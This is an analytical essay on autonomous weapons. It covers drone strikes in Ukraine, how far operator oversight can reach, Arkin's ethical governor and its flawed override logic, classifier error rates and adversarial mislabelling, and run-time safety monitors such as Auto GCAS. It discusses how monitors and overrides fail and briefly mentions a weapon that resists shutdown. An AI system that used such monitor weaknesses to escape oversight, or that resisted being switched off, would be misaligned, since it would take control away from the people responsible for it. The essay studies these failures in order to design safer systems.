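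Bondar told The New York Times that the Zaporizhzhia strike was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. She had written in her April report that Russia kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries, or if nobody could trace the deaths to a particular drone.

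"Fully autonomous" may also be the wrong label under the American definitions. If the Russian operators selected the tanks at one station as a specific target group, the drone was semi-autonomous. If they only gave it a place to search and a list of object types, it was an autonomous weapon. The ten quadcopters near Bakhmut fit that second definition much more clearly. The operators had no override in either case, so the classification does not change the danger to people near the target.

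The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia hit a building on the way to its target, so they do not seem to have died because the software chose the wrong target. A stricter rule about which objects the drone could attack would not have saved them, because it hit the building before it could attack the target it had chosen. More reliable flying might have saved them, but it would also have carried the warhead to propane tanks at a petrol station near people's homes, a danger the operators accepted when they chose the station.

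In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), León Castellanos-Jankiewicz draws a different lesson from the case, stressing that machine-learning systems can adapt in ways their designers did not foresee. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* raises the same concern about future weapons, but says that neither the Bakhmut nor the Zaporizhzhia case involved AI adapting to battlefield data. An ordinary navigation error is enough to explain the deaths.

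### The radio link as safeguard and weakness

A drone that operates without a radio link has no control signal for the enemy to jam or detect, so jamming makes autonomy attractive. But jamming also cuts off the operator who could correct the drone, so an override is least likely to work in the conditions that favour autonomous drones.

Maintaining a radio link between drone and operator also carries risks. An enemy who breaks into the link could send false commands, including an order to abort. Radio signals can also reveal the operator's position. The Cipher Brief reports that Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, has attacked Ukrainian drone crews well behind the front since 2024. One brigade reported losing up to 70% of its operators in a week, and another lost most of its launch sites and antennas.

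A fibre-optic cable avoids part of this dilemma. The drone unrolls the cable as it flies and receives commands through it instead of by radio, so jamming cannot cut the operator off. But the cable adds weight and reduces both payload and flight time. Bondar contrasts this with the Molniya's software, which provides similar resistance to jamming without these drawbacks. With the software, however, an operator cut off by jamming can no longer stop the attack.

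A less demanding option would be a receiver that accepts only an abort order. The drone would not have to transmit, and commanders could recall a group of drones if they discovered a fault or agreed to a ceasefire. They would not see what each drone was about to hit, and jamming could still block the order, but the drone would be safer than one with no such receiver.

### Supervision that exists on paper

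Even when the link works, operators can lose control of decisions if too many arrive at once. The Cipher Brief's main example is Avengers, a Ukrainian AI system that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera footage. People still check the targets and decide which to attack, and Ukrainian officials say the system filters information for human judgment rather than replacing that judgment. The Cipher Brief asks at what point this checking becomes "a fiction", with exhausted staff approving whatever the system recommends.

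At 12,000 targets a week, a new one appears about every 50 seconds. Checking each for two minutes would take 400 hours a week, the work of ten people on 40-hour weeks. Checking each carefully for 15 minutes would take 75 people. The volume alone does not make supervision impossible for a large army, but careful supervision requires many more people, and Ukraine's front-line units are at only 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, with some as low as 30%.

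The Cipher Brief's claim that oversight has weakened is plausible, but it gives no measurements of how long Ukrainian staff spend on a target or how often they reject one, so the extent of the decline is unknown. The rejection rate would be especially useful, though a very low one could mean either that the system is extremely accurate or that staff have stopped checking. Testing staff with a few deliberately wrong recommendations would show which.

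Air defence puts more pressure on the operator because the targets arrive together. Kokhanovskyy's company is developing ALITA, a battery of 64 interceptor drones that two people could run. An operator would still give the final command to destroy each target, as Ukrainian rules require. If the two people divided a full launch equally and took ten seconds over each approval, the last approvals would come after 5 minutes and 20 seconds. An interceptor at its top speed of 450 kilometres an hour could fly 40 kilometres in that time. In a mass attack, the operators would have to approve strikes faster, or they would approve some too late or let some targets through.

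Another Ukrainian interceptor, Octopus, is designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that waiting for approval in a mass attack could lead to more deaths than letting Octopus act under rules set in advance. That argument is reasonable for attacks on drones, which have no crew, and it resembles the case for automatic guns on ships. It is much weaker for weapons that search for targets on the ground, where soldiers and civilians may look alike on camera and waiting a minute usually endangers fewer people.

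### Accepting autonomy where operators are dying

Supporters of autonomous drones in Ukraine point to the danger soldiers face and the shortage of them. When Fedorov became defence minister, he disclosed that 200,000 troops were absent without leave and two million men were avoiding mobilisation. Wounded soldiers may wait 24 to 72 hours for evacuation, so they can lose a limb even to a treatable injury. Fedorov said that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". A country under attack by a larger army also loses lives if it refuses a weapon that spares its own soldiers.

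Danger to operators, a shortage of soldiers and jamming each call for a different remedy. The danger is a reason to move operators further away, and Fedorov's nearer-term goal was to let them fly drones from anywhere in the country. Late in 2025, Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days while people controlled them from safe locations. The shortage of soldiers is a reason to let each person supervise more drones. Only jamming is a direct reason to use drones that need no contact with an operator, and even then an army can choose whether a drone may look for new targets or must keep to the one its operator approved.

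The strongest reply to the supporters is that mistakes are hard to investigate. Small Wars Journal warns that a drone with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it difficult to check whether an attack was lawful. Castellanos-Jankiewicz goes further and says that in jammed missions it becomes impossible to verify what the drones saw or targeted. The Zaporizhzhia investigation suggests that this is too strong, because the recovered computers, which were in Ukrainian hands, still held maps and code. But the army that had launched the drones received no pictures and could not examine the wreckage, so it was less able than its enemy to learn what had gone wrong.

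A shared software fault can do more harm as the number of drones grows. Bondar cites reports of about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2, which carries one warhead, in September 2025. If an autonomous version were launched at that rate and a shared fault sent one drone in 50 to the wrong target, it would cause about 44 wrongful attacks in a month. Operators watching live video might notice a pattern after the first few and ground the rest. Without video, the launching army would have to learn of the wrongful attacks from the other side's reports, which it might dismiss as propaganda.

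An army can reduce this risk by launching a few autonomous drones first, inspecting the results with piloted drones, and holding back the rest until it has seen those results. The testers near Bakhmut did inspect their results. But piloted drones need a working link, so the jamming that led the army to choose autonomous drones may also keep it from checking what they hit.

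## Ronald Arkin's ethical governor and the problem of robust perception

If nobody can call off a drone, only its own software can keep it from attacking the wrong target. The software can fail because it lacks a rule against the attack, or because it has the rule but mistakes an ambulance for a tank. Writing the rule seems easier than preventing the mistake, since armies already write down whom their soldiers may attack. If so, robust perception is harder to ensure than ethical decision-making, and engineers should worry more about whether a weapon identifies targets correctly than about its rules.

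In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a system that makes it possible to test this claim. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he assumes that people will go on fighting wars. He believes soldiers kill civilians so often, through crime, carelessness and error, that robots might eventually do better. The US Army funded a proof of concept with a three-year grant of $300,000. When asked whether the Pentagon meant to use the result, Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that "you never really know".

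### A veto between the robot and its weapon

Arkin named his ethical governor after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor is a run-time monitor between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the software selects a lethal action, the governor checks it against written rules and either passes it on or blocks it. If it blocks the action, the weapon stays in its safe state and does not fire.

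The check has five steps:

1. The sensors label each possible target, for example as a combatant or a non-combatant, and attach a number for how certain the label is. Planners set a minimum certainty before the mission.
2. The governor turns the sensor data, the map and the mission plan into short statements, such as "target within kill zone" or "target near a cultural landmark".
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions. Those from the law of war stay the same from mission to mission, while others come from the current rules of engagement. One prohibition that applies is enough to block the attack.
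4. It looks for an obligation, an order for this mission that requires an attack on this kind of target. Without one, the weapon can't fire even if nothing forbids it.
5. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that harms civilians least while still destroying the target. If the harm is still too great for the value of the target, it blocks the attack.

Let *c* be the certainty of the label and *c*₀ the minimum for the mission. Let *h* be the expected harm to civilians, and *H*(*v*) the most harm the planners accept for a target of military value *v*. The weapon may fire only if

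*c* ≥ *c*₀, no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and *h* ≤ *H*(*v*).

In the prototype, each target had a value *v* from 1 to 5. A value of 1 justified no harm to civilians, 2 justified a low level, 3 or 4 a medium level, and 5 a high level. Arkin's group made up these settings for the demonstration.

The fourth step is stricter than the rule for soldiers, who may attack a lawful target without an order to attack that kind of target. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) argues that every lethal action should be obligatory because an explicit order makes it easier to establish who is responsible.

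The third step can fail because a prohibition applies only if the governor has the fact that triggers it. If nobody has marked a shrine on the map and the sensors miss it, the statement "target near a cultural landmark" never appears, and the governor treats the place as empty ground. Patriot's rules had a similar weakness in 2003, when they counted a friendly aircraft's failure to answer as a sign of a hostile missile. A more cautious governor would require positive evidence that no protected site is nearby, but it would permit far fewer attacks.

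### Responsibility and override

The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because someone must be responsible for a war crime, and nobody could fairly be blamed for one committed by a machine. Arkin and colleagues answered with a responsibility adviser, a program that the operator has to work through before a mission. It checks who the operator is and when they last trained, and offers missions that a commander has already approved. It then displays each obligation to use force, along with related cases from the news, and the operator accepts the obligations one at a time. The program then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

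People can override the governor's decisions during the mission. One operator can stop an attack at once from the console. To permit an attack the governor has blocked, two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must give coded approval, and the system reports the decision to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues include this second override because the philosopher Michael Walzer accepts that a commander facing an "imminent catastrophe" may override the laws of war. They want a human, never the robot, to carry the guilt for doing so. But they add that it may be wise to leave this override out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

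Making it easier to stop an attack than to permit one is sensible, but the design of Arkin's ethical governor undermines this aim. It combines the governor's permission with the operator's override through an exclusive OR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Weapon cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | Weapon can fire |
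| May fire | Off | Weapon can fire |
| May fire | On | Weapon cannot fire |

Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator overrides it, so the weapon cannot fire. The governor keeps re-examining the situation. If it then detects a hospital and withdraws its permission while the override is still on, the two decisions to stop cancel each other out, and the weapon moves from the last row of the table to the second and can fire. The two-person rule might prevent this if the software records which kind of override the operator gave. A simpler remedy is to let the weapon fire only if the governor permits it and nobody has pressed stop, so that either the governor or a human can block the attack alone.

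### What the simulations took as given

Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated drone whose main software tried to attack every enemy it recognised, so only the governor could prevent an unlawful attack. In one scenario, based on an event the Associated Press reported in 2006, enemy fighters had gathered in a cemetery for a funeral. The drone identified them correctly, and the governor blocked the attack because its rules protected the cemetery as cultural property.

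In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building. It then found one that spared both, though anyone in the taxi might have died.

The responsibility adviser had a smaller trial, in which an experimenter played a new user. The program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions for the cemetery mission and for a mission based on video of a helicopter attack, in which the pilot was ordered to kill a wounded man. The trial did not test whether reading this text changes how an operator behaves, which was left for later experiments.

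All these results depended on information that the simulation supplied, including which people were fighters, where the hospital stood and how much damage each weapon would do. People had also entered the value of each target and the harm it justified. The group called accurate target recognition a major assumption of its research and expected engineers to achieve it eventually. The scenarios therefore show that the rules work when every input is correct. In the convoy scenario, the governor stayed within the mission's limits only if there were few people in the taxi, and an aerial camera may not be able to count passengers under a roof.

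Similar logic has worked in other settings. In a 2017 chapter for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), Arkin describes undersea vehicles from the US Naval Postgraduate School that search an area while avoiding forbidden regions. He also describes a governor for a small robot that intervenes when relations between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver become strained. The undersea vehicles have the easier task because their rule concerns only their own position, which they can measure.

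### How an obedient weapon attacks the wrong vehicles

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* suggests that engineers may be able to verify a machine without modelling the whole world, by proving only that it acts correctly given the knowledge it has. They could probably do this for Arkin's governor, whose rules are ordinary logic. But the guarantee would depend on several assumptions, including correct labels from the sensors, so a wrong label would void it even if the governor itself worked as designed.

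Suppose an area contains 20 military vehicles and 2,000 civilian ones. A weapon has one rule, to attack only vehicles that its classifier labels as military. The classifier detects 95% of the military vehicles and mislabels 1% of the civilian ones as military. The weapon attacks 19 military and 20 civilian vehicles, so more than half of its attacks are wrongful even though all 39 follow its rule.

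| False alarm rate | Military vehicles attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Share of attacks on military vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 40 | 32% |
| 1% | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 19 | 2 | 90% |
| 0.05% | 19 | 1 | 95% |

Even a rise in false alarms from 1% to 2% would put another 20 civilian vehicles under attack, while a much larger fall in detection, from 95% to 80%, would spare three military vehicles and endanger no more civilian ones. A buyer can't see this difference in a single accuracy figure, and so needs both rates and a count of the civilian traffic.

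Arkin's minimum certainty requirement does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose developers test the classifier on 100 military and 100 civilian vehicles, and it labels 95 of the military vehicles and one of the civilian vehicles as military. The military label is then right 99% of the time, which would satisfy a planner who demands 98% certainty. But if civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by a hundred to one where the weapon is used, the same classifier's military label is right only 49% of the time. The 99% figure would apply only if the mix of vehicles in the area matched the mix in the test.

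A second sensor helps only if, unlike a second Patriot battery, it does not share the first one's errors. If the two sensors err independently and equally often, and the weapon attacks only when both identify a vehicle as military, the expected number of civilian vehicles attacked falls from 20 to 0.2, and the weapon still hits 18 of the 20 military ones.

The responsibility adviser would not have warned anyone about the 20 civilian vehicles. Arkin and colleagues require it to explain how the system decides who or what is a legitimate target, but an operator can understand the method without knowing how often it fails. The operator in this example would accept an obligation to attack military vehicles, type their name and take responsibility for 20 wrongful attacks without having been shown that any were expected. The adviser would be more useful if it displayed the expected number of wrongful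 attacks for the area for the operator to accept.

### Conditions the classifier has not met

Error rates also change after testing. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, explain that a classifier loses accuracy when the world changes and nobody retrains it. The longer a war lasts, the less the battlefield may resemble the images the classifier was trained on, and a new uniform can make soldiers harder to recognise. The paper relies on hypothetical scenarios and gives no measurements. Some of the dangers it lists, such as a weapon that resists being switched off, concern AI much more general than a vehicle classifier.

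Civilian researchers have measured how much worse image recognition performs on unfamiliar images. Andrei Barbu and colleagues built the test set ObjectNet (2019) from photographs of household objects at odd angles and in unusual places. Recognition programs scored 40 to 45% lower on it than on standard tests. In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI reported that their model CLIP, trained on captioned images, closed up to 75% of the gap in accuracy between standard and unfamiliar test images.

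However, CLIP's ability to read, which helped it with unfamiliar pictures, also gave people a new way to mislead it. When Gabriel Goh and colleagues, also at OpenAI, stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, the model identified the apple as an iPod with more than 99% confidence. A governor that required at least 99% certainty would have accepted that identification.

Multimodal models, which process text and images together, can also report what is usual instead of what is in the picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo et al., 2025) tested leading models on altered pictures of familiar things, such as the three-stripe Adidas logo with a fourth stripe added. The models counted correctly in only about 17% of these pictures. Later models may do much better, and counting stripes is very different from choosing targets. But the error resembles the one on the USS Vincennes,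 where the crew interpreted new information to fit the attack they expected. Arkin lists freedom from this "scenario fulfillment" among the advantages robots could have over soldiers. The stripe experiment suggests engineers would have to build that advantage in and test for it.

In war, an enemy also looks for whatever the classifier gets wrong. A decoy that draws fire wastes ammunition, but disguise can be more dangerous for civilians. If military vehicles look like farm trucks, an attacker must either miss more of them or accept weaker evidence and attack more real farm trucks. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, gave a similar warning in *Potential and Peril*, published in Communications of the ACM. He called the technology "brittle" and said the battlefield was the last place for systems that learn from data in their environment.

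### What Anthropic told the Pentagon

Reliability was also an issue in the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military use of the company's models. In a statement Anthropic published in February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would not allow its models to be used in fully autonomous weapons because frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

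Amodei gave two reasons that bear on different parts of the claim. Fortune (2026) reported that he pointed to "basic unpredictability" in today's models, which is a problem of robustness. According to an earlier Fortune report (2026), he also warned that without proper oversight, the weapons could not be relied on for the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day. The second reason concerns judgment, so Anthropic's position does not support the idea that the ethical part is already solved.

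Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, responded by calling Amodei a liar with a "God complex". The Pentagon also argued that private companies should not dictate how the military operates, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*. This may be a good argument about who should decide, but it does not rebut the claim that the models are unreliable.

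The courts did not settle that question either. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by labelling it a supply chain risk. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label under a different rule. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into its model, which the Pentagon feared could block authorised work.

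Amodei's claim deserves some weight because he knows the models well and his company risked a lot of business by making it. But it is one developer's judgment, without an error rate that anyone could check. It also concerns large general-purpose models. A small program that follows a truck in a camera image could be more or less reliable, and only tests of that program would show which.

### Judgments that are hard to write down

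Opponents of autonomous weapons deny that the ethical part is easy. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that two basic duties under the law of war depend on human judgment. The duty of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the expected military advantage.

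Their example for distinction is a frightened mother who runs after her children because they are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier can recognise her fear and the children's game, while a machine might detect only a running person and two armed ones. A sharper camera could show that the guns are toys but not why the mother is running.

Critics of Arkin's approach divide proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose the weapon and aiming point that do the least harm once someone has decided to attack. The hard problem is to decide whether the attack is worth that harm. The governor's search deals with the easy problem. For the hard one, it uses a table in which a person has already specified that a target of value 3 justifies medium harm but a target of value 2 does not. The governor cannot derive those entries, so a human has made the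 ethical decision in advance, without seeing the people it will affect.

Arkin concedes much of this in his chapter for UNODA. Ethical rules are usually abstract, he writes, and their terms are open to interpretation. Even when a rule clearly applies, the action it calls for may be vague, and several rules may conflict. In 2017, he thought battlefield use of such systems was probably "a decade or two away".

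*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* was more pessimistic about writing the law out in full. It said that even a literal version was far beyond the capabilities of the time. A literal version would also work badly, because lawmakers expect people to interpret a law case by case. The survey also said that programmers often find it harder to write a correct specification than correct code, which counts against the assumption that rules are the easy part.

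Large language models can now apply a legal text to a case without first translating it into logic. This avoids part of the difficulty but gives up the governor's main advantage. Arkin and colleagues kept this kind of machine learning out of the ethical components because people can inspect and correct written rules. People can't read a language model's working rules in the same way, so they can't prove that the weapon obeys them.

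Arkin's main reply to his critics is that a robot need not be perfectly ethical, only more ethical than human soldiers. He made this argument in 2015, answering supporters of a ban in Communications of the ACM's *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*. A robot can hold its fire when it is unsure, because it does not have to protect itself. He would limit robots to missions where "bounded morality" is enough, meaning moral standards that cover only the situations the designers planned for. He would use them in intense wars between states, alongside soldiers and with a human override, and keep them out of counterinsurgencies, where civilians are more often nearby. He supports a moratorium until researchers can show a benefit for civilians.

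Kevin Jon Heller, an international law scholar, goes further in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, reasons calmly and acts as intended. According to psychological research, biases, fear and anger distort people's perception, reasoning and actions, especially in combat. If human judgment in context fails often enough, a machine without such judgment could still break the law less often than a human soldier.

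These replies work well against anyone who assumes that a decision is sound because a human made it, an assumption that the 290 deaths on Iran Air Flight 655 show to be wrong. They do not establish that machines do better. Testing that would require comparing soldiers and machines in the same area with the same civilians present, because a soldier who mistook 1% of 2,000 civilian vehicles for military ones would also misidentify 20. The soldier's one advantage is the ability to doubt the next target after finding a family in the first wrecked car, whereas a classifier keeps making errors at the same rate.

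Arkin's point about holding fire also depends on perception. A robot that waits when unsure protects civilians only if its certainty drops when it is wrong, and certainty did not drop in the case of the labelled apple. His example missions also differ in how bounded they are. A demilitarised zone contains few civilians, but a robot clearing rooms may find a resident, a fighter or a fighter about to surrender behind any door.

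### Where the claim holds

The two sides disagree partly because they draw the line between perceiving and judging in different places. The governor has a simple rule for an enemy who surrenders or is wounded. It treats the person as a non-combatant and calls friendly forces to take a prisoner. The hard part is recognising a surrender from raised hands or a dropped rifle, and telling it from a trick. Whether people conclude that the main difficulty is robustness or ethics depends on whether they call this task perception or judgment.

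The claim holds for simple, codified rules whose terms a machine can measure. "Stay inside this area" and "do not attack within 500 metres of a listed hospital" take a few lines of code, and engineers can prove that the software obeys them. It is much harder to guarantee that the weapon has its position right and that the list includes a field hospital that opened yesterday. Designers can also make such rules stricter than the law. For example, the law may permit an attack on a cemetery that the enemy has fortified, but designers can program a robot never to attack cemeteries, and the only consequence is that it misses some lawful targets.

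The claim does not hold for all of the law of war. With perfect sensors, a weapon could establish that four civilians are standing beside a missile launcher, but it still could not determine whether their deaths would be excessive. Nobody can measure robustness for a task until someone has defined the right result. For proportionality, and for much of distinction between people, both problems are unsolved and there is no good way to rank them.

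Narrow missions make both problems smaller. In an area with 20 military and 20 civilian vehicles, the classifier from the example would make 0.2 wrongful attacks on average, down from 20. But most of that protection comes from the commander's choice of an area with few civilians, and that choice can become wrong within hours if refugees start using a newly opened road. A governor could guard against this by checking the planners' estimates. If they expected 20 civilian vehicles and the sensors counted 200, the weapon would stop attacking until a person had reviewed the area again.

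## Aircraft safety systems that take control automatically

Arkin's governor only blocked a simulated drone, but since 2014 American F-16 fighters have carried a fail-safe that takes control from a real pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) stops a working aircraft from hitting the ground when its pilot has passed out or lost track of which way is up. It acts without an order and has a good record, so it can help show what a similar fail-safe on a weapon would need.

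### How the system prevents a crash

Auto GCAS continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain profile built from elevation data stored on board. When the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity), according to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. The system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is certain to clear the ground.

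In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover, and a cockpit warning signalled him to pull up, but neither could help while he was unconscious. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student told Thuloweit that he woke, saw the ground coming and began to pull, but the system had already started the recovery.

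One of the first pilots the system saved was flying an F-16 on a steep strafing run. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive a split second before it would have crashed. So software has already cut short a human pilot's attack, without needing any information about the target.

### The record

Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, quoted in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), and gave the count while announcing a sale to Israel. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an undated count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, so the company's figure is believable.

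Counting a recovery as a save requires a judgment about what would have happened without the system. The Arizona student had woken up and might have recovered on his own, though at more than 900 feet a second he had very little time. The count also leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent and unnecessary recoveries.

Better evidence comes from the tests before the Air Force installed Auto GCAS, in which Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights and no failures. Flights into terrain cause 75% of F-16 fatalities, and AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of them. The F-35 has had it since 2019, and the US Navy will begin installing it on two more aircraft types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

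### A rule against needless interventions

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and it can't prevent collisions when it is off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

To apply the second requirement, the designers needed to know when a recovery counts as interference. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how many seconds remained before a recovery would just scrape the ground, and used the results to choose a limit of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so a system that steps in with less time to spare doesn't interrupt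 anything the pilot meant to do. The student's F-16 was falling fast enough to drop at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, start one manually, or choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying. The system doesn't activate during landings or aerial refuelling. It also switches off when a part it depends on has failed, because with a faulty navigation unit it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

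An aircraft's safety system can safely stand down after a fault only because a pilot is flying the aircraft. If the monitor on an autonomous weapon stood down, nothing would check the weapon's software. The weapon would therefore have to stop attacking whenever its monitor failed, so a broken sensor in the monitor would disable a weapon that otherwise worked. An army may accept that for a drone hunting trucks, but a ship's crew facing incoming missiles probably would not.

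### The general design

Engineers call this kind of protection run-time assurance. An early and simple form of it is the simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. It has three parts:

- a complex main controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network;
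- a simple fallback controller, which engineers have verified;
- a run-time monitor, also verified, which switches to the fallback when the system nears a limit.

With Auto GCAS, the pilot is the main controller and the roll and pull is the fallback. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as another example of this arrangement. Its main controller is highly optimised, while a second controller, based on the older and simpler 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

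The proof of safety covers only the monitor and the fallback, so developers can change the main controller without repeating the proof. This is attractive for weapons whose software changes every few weeks. Hobbs and colleagues add that developers who use run-time assurance still need some confidence in the main controller.

The monitor has to act before the system reaches its limit. For example, suppose a car is heading for a wall at speed *v*, the wall is a distance *d* away, and the brakes can slow the car at a rate *a*. The car can still stop only if

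*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

A car 25 metres from a wall can stop from 20 metres a second if its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second. At 30 metres a second, a crash is already unavoidable, whatever the controller does. The last safe moment to brake is when the car's stopping distance equals its distance from the wall, and a monitor that waits until then interferes as little as possible. This works only if the measurements are right. If the monitor measures 25 metres but the wall is really 15 metres away, it will brake too late, even though its logic is correct.

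### The X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and be flown by software. In 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a simulated dogfighting contest between AI agents, and the winner then beat an expert human pilot. Developers later put an agent on the X-62A, and it flew several sorties against simulated adversaries, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024).

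*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analysed a planned test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation with another. Run-time assurance was meant to prevent a collision, and a human safety pilot on board was "the last line of safety". The planners left extra space between the aircraft so that the pilot would have time to recover if the software broke a limit. They also planned every scenario and tried it in simulation before the flight.

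A later project, Have Remy, used the X-62A to test AI agents that dodge simulated missiles. According to SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*, the pilots took off, handed control to the AI with a tablet computer and stood by to take over. The article doesn't report how often they had to do so, so it's unclear how much the safety of the flights depended on the pilots.

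The most detailed results come from flights with a human at the controls. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe 14 tests over five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. Their system doesn't switch abruptly to a fallback. It blends the two commands:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × fallback command.

Far from any limit, *λ* is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. It rises to 1 at the edge of the safe region, where the fallback has full control. The pilots deliberately tried to exceed limits on altitude, position and g-force. All 14 tests succeeded. In one, the aircraft briefly exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g because it responded to commands with a slight delay. The altitude floor was at 18,700 feet, so the pilot would have had plenty of room to recover even from a complete failure.

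Limits of this kind have also restrained a neural network, but only in simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a network trained by trial and error in control of a simulated X-62A, and the limits kept the aircraft from colliding or leaving its permitted area. This is good evidence that a simple monitor can restrain a complex controller when the limits concern the aircraft's own motion, but not that it can do so when the controller chooses targets. The X-62A has no real-world combat sensors and does not face jamming or uncooperative enemies, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

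### What a weapon's monitor would have to know

Auto GCAS has a simpler task than a monitor that has to stop wrongful attacks. It needs data on the aircraft's position and motion and on the location of the ground. Because the ground doesn't move, engineers can map it years in advance, and no enemy disguises it. Once the aircraft is climbing away, it is no longer in danger of hitting the ground.

A wrongful attack has no boundary of this kind, because a weapon can be in the right place, on time and working perfectly while it aims at an ambulance. To detect the mistake, the monitor must correctly identify the target, which the main system has just failed to do. The perception errors that made Arkin's governor fail would make this monitor fail too.

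Adding duplicate computers may not help. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicates remain vulnerable to the correlated faults common in machine-learning components, and favours different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. A heat sensor might expose a wooden decoy that fools a camera, but neither may be able to tell a truck full of soldiers from a truck full of refugees.

A weapon also can't blend its commands as the X-62A did, because it either fires or holds fire, and holding fire is not always safe.

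Auto GCAS's approach of waiting before it intervenes can also work for some weapons. If a missile or drone can still turn away after launch, its monitor could keep checking until the last moment at which turning away would spare the people near the target, when the camera's view is usually best. This approach doesn't work for a gun, because nobody can recall a shell after it is fired.

Monitors can detect some failures without information about the target. Hobbs and colleagues describe monitors that watch for values outside a reasonable range and for a missing "heartbeat", the signal a component sends regularly to show that it is running. A weapon's monitor could detect a frozen camera or a position that jumps by a kilometre in a second. These checks catch broken parts, but they miss a working classifier that confidently mislabels a bus.

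### Twenty-one proper attacks for each fault caught

A monitor that evaluates targets will also stop some attacks it should have allowed. Suppose a weapon makes 100,000 attacks, of which 100 are faulty, and its monitor stops 95% of the faulty ones and 2% of the rest. It would stop 95 faulty attacks and 1,998 proper ones, or about 21 proper attacks for each faulty one.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the consequences of an abort. If the targets are parked trucks, the army loses 2% of its proper attacks and can often try again, which seems a small loss for sparing 95 groups of people. If the targets are missiles approaching ships, the system aborts defensive shots at 1,998 of the missiles. Hobbs and colleagues make a similar comparison between Auto GCAS and a lift. A lift door should reopen at the slightest doubt, because a false alarm delays passengers by a few seconds, whereas a needless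 recovery by Auto GCAS can ruin a fighter's mission.

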